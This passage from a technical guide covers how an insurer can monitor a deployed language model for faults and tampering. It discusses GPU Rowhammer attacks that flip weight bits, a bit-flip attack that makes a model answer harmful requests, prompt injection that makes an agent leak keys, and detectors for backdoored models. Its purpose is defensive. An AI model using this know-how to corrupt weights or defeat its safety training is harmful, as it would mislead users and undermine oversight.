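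If the dummy key is never sent out, the insurer has learned little about triggers that the test did not include. If it is sent out, the model may still be uncompromised, because a hostile instruction in a document can make an unaltered agent leak data too. Repeating the session several times with the same documents, on both the suspect model and a trusted one, helps to identify the cause. If only the suspect model sends the key, the insurer has good reason to blame it.

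## Monitoring a running model for wrong outputs

A model can pass every check before release and start giving wrong answers a month later. A flipped bit in a server's memory can corrupt the loaded weights while the file on disk keeps its correct hash. A server can also have the right weights but make errors when converting the model's output probabilities into text. Finding such faults requires testing for as long as the service runs.

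### Bits that change in memory

A graphics processor (GPU) holds a model's weights in its own memory, as rows of electrical charges. If a program reads one row many times in quick succession, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows, and a stored 0 can become a 1 or the reverse. Causing this deliberately is known as Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000, where they flipped eight bits.

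They then tested single-bit flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 0.08% for ResNet50, and from 71.3% to 0.08% on average across all five. The classifiers choose among 1,000 classes, so random guessing would score 0.1%. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but an attacker would not need that many, since eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the average accuracy. Two other flips, in less important bits, hardly changed the results.

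The difference comes from how a computer stores a number. A 16-bit weight has one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the fraction f:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

For a weight of 0.05, the stored exponent e is 10, or 01010 in binary. If the first of those five bits becomes 1, e becomes 26, and the weight grows 65,536-fold to about 3,276 and dominates its layer's output. Changing the last bit of the fraction instead raises the weight by only 0.00003. Almost any weight in a model is vulnerable to the larger change, because every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the first exponent bit.

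Almost any test question would reveal damage this severe, but an attacker who can choose which bits to flip could do subtler damage. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson et al., 2025) reports that flipping at most 25 chosen bits can make a language model answer harmful requests. Test questions about policy terms might not reveal that change.

The attack on the classifiers is hard to carry out because the attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's weights placed next to memory the attacker controls. An insurer that rents a whole GPU doesn't share it with other customers, but an intruder's program on the insurer's machine could still carry out the attack.

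### What error-correcting memory costs and misses

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. On cards like the A6000, it can repair one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. If three or more bits are wrong, it may "correct" the block to another wrong value without warning. Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3–10% in machine-learning programs, and the check bits take up about 6.5% of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) notes that people who do not share their GPU may leave ECC off to avoid losing speed and memory.

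*GPUBreach* and two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, changed the tables that the GPU uses to locate data instead of targeting the weights directly. This gave the attacker control of the whole computer, which is enough to replace the weights, the system prompt or the answers.

ECC stopped all of these attacks, and Nvidia recommends it for that reason. Lin, Qu and colleagues (*GPUThor*, 2026) then found a way to read the rows next to the target much more often. On the A6000, the number of flips per gigabyte rose to about 114,000, from 16 in the first attack and 758 in GDDRHammer. In tests on four types of card with ECC off, they found 387 blocks with two flipped bits, which ECC could have detected but not corrected, and two blocks with three.

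Lin and colleagues also attacked an A6000 with ECC on. It had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each made the card unusable until someone reset it. But the card kept working for about ten milliseconds after it detected an error, long enough to use the corrupted data. After about four days of preparation, they could take over the computer. They found no bit flips on the newer cards they tested, or on those with other types of memory, so the result applies to one generation of hardware that many data centres and workstations still use.

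The insurer should still turn ECC on. It repairs accidental single-bit flips, makes an attack much slower, and counts the errors it has corrected, so a sudden rise in the count can reveal an attack. The counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so the alarm should respond to the first unusual increase. A replaced memory row is another warning sign, because the card replaces a row after an uncorrectable error, but silent errors do not trigger a replacement.

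### Faults that nobody planted

Ordinary software mistakes can degrade a service in much the same way. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs that affected the company's Claude models at the same time. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes three later changes to its coding tool and related products.

| Fault | Dates | Effect |
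|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long conversations | From 5 August 2025; fix began on 4 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong setting in text generation | 25 August–2 September 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug | Late August–12 September 2025 | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choice |
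| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March–7 April 2026 | Less capable answers |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April 2026 | Forgetful and repetitive answers |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16–20 April 2026 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

None of these faults involved a change to the weights, so comparing model files would have found nothing.

In 2025, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, spot checks and initial releases to small groups of users to catch faults in Claude. It concluded that its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Suppose a misrouted request is ten percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points, and at 16% it falls by 1.6 points. A benchmark with 500 questions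 and a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so neither drop would stand out from the noise. The misrouting was still serious for some users, because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

The compiler bug was even harder to find. It depended on how many requests the server processed together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and then work. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed it. Privacy rules limited their access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and they did not immediately connect a surge of complaints on 29 August with a routine change to traffic distribution that day.

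In 2026, the deletion bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff because it appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it difficult to reproduce. Anthropic says specific examples from users made the diagnosis possible. By then, according to Fortune (2026), some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and complained that the company had dismissed their reports.

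Both accounts are unusually informative, although they come from the company responsible and outsiders cannot check the percentages. By contrast, when OpenAI opened an incident about GPT-6.1 Sol on 27 October 2026, the first notice on its status page, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), mentioned only "degraded performance". Customers could not tell from it whether the answers were wrong or merely slow.

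### Fixed questions and random samples

An organisation that runs its own model can start with a fixed set of questions whose answers it knows. The insurer might write 1,000 questions about its policies, record the approved model's answers, and repeat the questions every night and after every change. The questions should go through the same prompt, documents and filters as an employee's, and should reach every server. Some should be asked late in a long conversation or after a pause, because a fault like the deletion bug would not affect a new conversation.

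The insurer should compare the results question by question. Suppose 12 answers have changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by only one point, which would mean little if the two runs had used different questions. But if the changes were random, they would be equally likely in each direction, and the chance of at least 12 of the 14 being for the worse would be about 0.6%.

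Fixed questions cannot cover everything employees ask, so someone should also review a random sample of real answers. By the formula for repeated attempts, the reviewer needs 598 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.5% of answers. If the reviewer recognises only four in five wrong answers, the number rises to about 750. At 100 answers a day, reviewing 598 would take six days, and two of the faults in the table would have ended or nearly ended by then if the review had begun when they did. The insurer can review more answers a day or accept the delay.

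A single wrong answer also does not show that the service has become worse. The insurer would need about 4,700 answers from each period being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 1%, with a 5% false-positive rate.

These numbers hold only if the sample can contain the fault. If nobody asks a question that contains a backdoor's trigger, checking a million answers is no more likely to reveal the backdoor than checking 600.

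### Checking the loaded weights

To find flipped bits, a program can read the weights back from the GPU's memory at regular intervals and compute a checksum. A single flip always changes a suitable checksum. The program has to compare each result with a checksum recorded immediately after a verified load, because the server may rearrange or convert the weights as it loads them. An A6000 can read up to 768 GB a second, so reading all 48 GB of its memory should take well under a second, and a check every ten minutes would take little of the GPU's time.

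The checksum covers only the weights, so it misses errors in the temporary numbers the model computes for each answer. An intruder who controls the machine can also falsify its result. The checksum would have missed all six of Anthropic's faults.

A reference copy can help find some wrong outputs. The insurer keeps a verified model on a separate machine, sends it a sample of the requests that the live service has answered, and compares the probabilities the two models gave each token. Small numerical differences are normal, so the insurer should first measure how much two healthy copies differ. Running the reference on different hardware with simpler software helps, since an identical machine might have the same bug. For instance, the operation behind Anthropic's compiler bug gave correct results on ordinary processors. The comparison has to include results from the live requests, because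 a replay with fewer simultaneous requests might not reproduce the fault.

### Output statistics and user reports

The insurer can also track statistics that don't require knowing the correct answers, such as the average probability of the generated tokens, the length of answers, and the shares of answers that are refusals or contain characters from an unexpected alphabet. Checking for unexpected characters would have quickly revealed the Thai and Chinese ones, and Anthropic has since added such a test to its release process.

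Each statistic needs a limit, and a common choice is three standard deviations from the usual value. If the statistics are normally distributed, each exceeds that limit by chance 0.27% of the time. With 20 statistics measured every hour, this produces about 1.3 false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore them. A limit of four standard deviations would produce about one a month. The usual value should be calculated from the same hour of the week in previous weeks, because employees ask different questions on Monday morning than on Saturday night.

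The insurer should handle user reports just as systematically, since they were the first sign of trouble in both of Anthropic's accounts. If the employee agrees, a report button can attach the request, the answer, the server's name and the version of every component. The insurer can then count reports by server and compare the counts with its change log. If ten complaints concern one server and follow Tuesday's update, the insurer has a much better idea of where to look than it would from general complaints about "worse answers".

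### Detecting a change from outside

A customer who receives only text can still test whether a service has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, 2024) describes such a test. The customer collects several answers to each of a set of prompts, either from a trusted copy of the model or from the service at an earlier date, and later collects a second set from the service using the same prompts. If nothing has changed, answers from different sets should be as similar as answers from the same set.

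Let k be a measure of similarity, such as the share of positions at which two answers have the same token. The test computes

D = average k within the old group + average k within the new group − 2 × average k between the groups

If the averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55, D is 0.12. To judge whether this is large, a program pools the answers to each prompt, divides them at random into two new groups, and computes D again. It does this 999 times. If eight of the random divisions give a D of at least 0.12, the probability of a D this large from an unchanged service is about (1 + 8)/1,000, or 0.9%.

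Gao and colleagues detected the typical alteration they tested, such as a conversion to lower precision, 77.4% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave different answers from Meta's released weights. At a 5% false-positive rate, one or two would have failed by chance. A provider may also have had a harmless reason for the difference, such as a slightly different chat template, so the result does not mean that all 11 services were faulty.

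The customer also has to allow for repeated testing. A weekly test with a 5% false-positive rate would raise two or three false alarms a year, so a rate of 0.1% is more sensible. The test is also poor at finding rare faults. If 0.5% of answers are wrong, a sample of 250 will probably contain about one wrong answer, far too few to change the averages.

Later methods need fewer or less conspicuous requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) compares the service's answers with those of a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to have any rank among the local answers. This test avoids repeated requests, which a dishonest provider could recognise and send to the correct model. If the service returns probabilities, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) requests only one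 token at a time and compares its average log-probability over time. The paper reports that this method costs about a thousandth as much as earlier ones and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Because the method is so sensitive, it also detects many changes that no user would notice, so a customer should test the model's accuracy after an alarm.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

A customer who has the weights and some cooperation from the provider can check individual answers. The computer draws each token using pseudorandom numbers generated from a seed, so the same probabilities, seed and procedure produce the same token.

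*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the customer runs the prompt and the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks at each position whether the shared seed would have produced the provider's token. Numerical noise causes occasional mismatches, but a different model or a sampling fault causes many more. The paper reports that 300 tokens were enough to distinguish four-bit versions from the original models almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999).

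The customer can recompute a random sample of answers rather than all of them. If the provider uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The customer must choose the sample after receiving the answers, so that the provider cannot treat those requests differently. For a closed model, only the provider or an auditor with access to the weights could recompute the answers. Recomputation also cannot reveal a fault in the released model, because the trusted copy would reproduce the planted answer.

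### Detectors that watch for backdoors

Some programs look for a backdoor as it activates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *ConfGuard* that backdoored models generate planted text with unusually steady confidence, whereas ordinary answers have points where several continuations are plausible. Their detector counts consecutive tokens for which the model's top choice has a probability above 0.99. If the count exceeds ten, it stops the answer and reports a backdoor. The detector needs only the probability of the top token, and it increased response time by 0.4%.

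In tests on three models with seven or eight billion weights, it detected an average of 94% to nearly 100% of the planted texts, depending on the model and dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B with general chat questions, it detected 99.3% and wrongly flagged 5.3% of clean inputs. It wrongly flagged 18.6% of clean inputs for a Qwen model on a set of common-sense questions, which Wang and colleagues suspect were in Qwen's training data.

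Even a 5.3% false-alarm rate is high when real triggers are rare. If one answer in 100,000 came from a backdoor, there would be more than 5,000 false alarms for each correct one. The tests also limited answers to 50 tokens, and longer answers are more likely to contain a predictable run of tokens. If every 50 tokens carried the same independent risk, a 500-token answer would have a 42% chance of a false alarm. An insurer's letters contain long standard clauses, so their false-alarm rate might be higher.

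The planted texts were also fixed strings, such as a command to download a program, and 10% of the training examples contained them. A backdoor that changes "excluded" to "covered" would not produce a run of ten suspicious tokens. ConfGuard is therefore more useful for an agent that issues commands than for an assistant that explains policies. The insurer could reduce the false alarms by running the flagged texts through a trusted model and ignoring any that are also highly predictable to that model.

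### Responding to an alarm

Restarting the server would erase a flipped bit, the best evidence of the cause. If it is safe to wait a few minutes, then before restarting the server, the insurer should take it out of service and save a copy of the loaded weights, the prompt and template in use, the GPU's error counters, and the relevant requests and answers. If the server may be sending out data, the insurer should cut its network connection at once and then save the same items.

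Meanwhile, employees can use a verified copy on another machine. It should be the last version that passed all the tests, with its own prompt, template and software, because the fault may lie in any of these. If no such copy exists, the insurer should return to handling claims without the assistant until it has one.

The saved evidence narrows the search for the cause:

| Finding | Likely cause |
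|---|---|
| The loaded weights differ from a fresh load of the approved file | A memory fault or interference with the running machine |
| The file's hash differs from the approved one | Someone replaced or edited the file |
| The weights match, but the prompt or template does not | Changed instructions, as in the Grok incident |
| Everything matches, but one server or type of hardware gives different answers | A software, hardware or routing fault |
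| Every verified copy gives the same wrong answer | A fault in the released model, such as poisoned training data |

The insurer then needs to find the people who received wrong answers. The fault began after the last successful check, so more frequent checks leave fewer answers to review. At 1,000 answers an hour, a checksum every ten minutes leaves up to about 170 answers to review, while a weekly one leaves up to 168,000. The insurer can rerun these requests on the verified copy of the model and compare the decisions rather than the wording, which will differ even without a fault if the service samples its outputs. A claims handler should examine every case in which the decision changed, starting with refused payments.

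The insurer should tell affected employees and customers before it knows everything. Its first notice can give the dates, the type of answer affected and what people should do in the meantime. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of its first incident, contains notices of this kind. Anthropic added another affected model to the log on 12 September and published the full explanation five days later.

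### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime, and to withstand faults as far as possible. Their providers must take measures to prevent and detect attacks such as poisoning. The Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but does not name tools that answer questions about flood claims.

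If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health or property, its provider must report it to the national authority. The provider must do so as soon as it establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that uses the system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the provider immediately of a serious incident.

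These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, including insurance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025.

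Data protection law already applies to all these systems. If a wrong answer reveals one claimant's file to another, the insurer normally has 72 hours from discovering the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.
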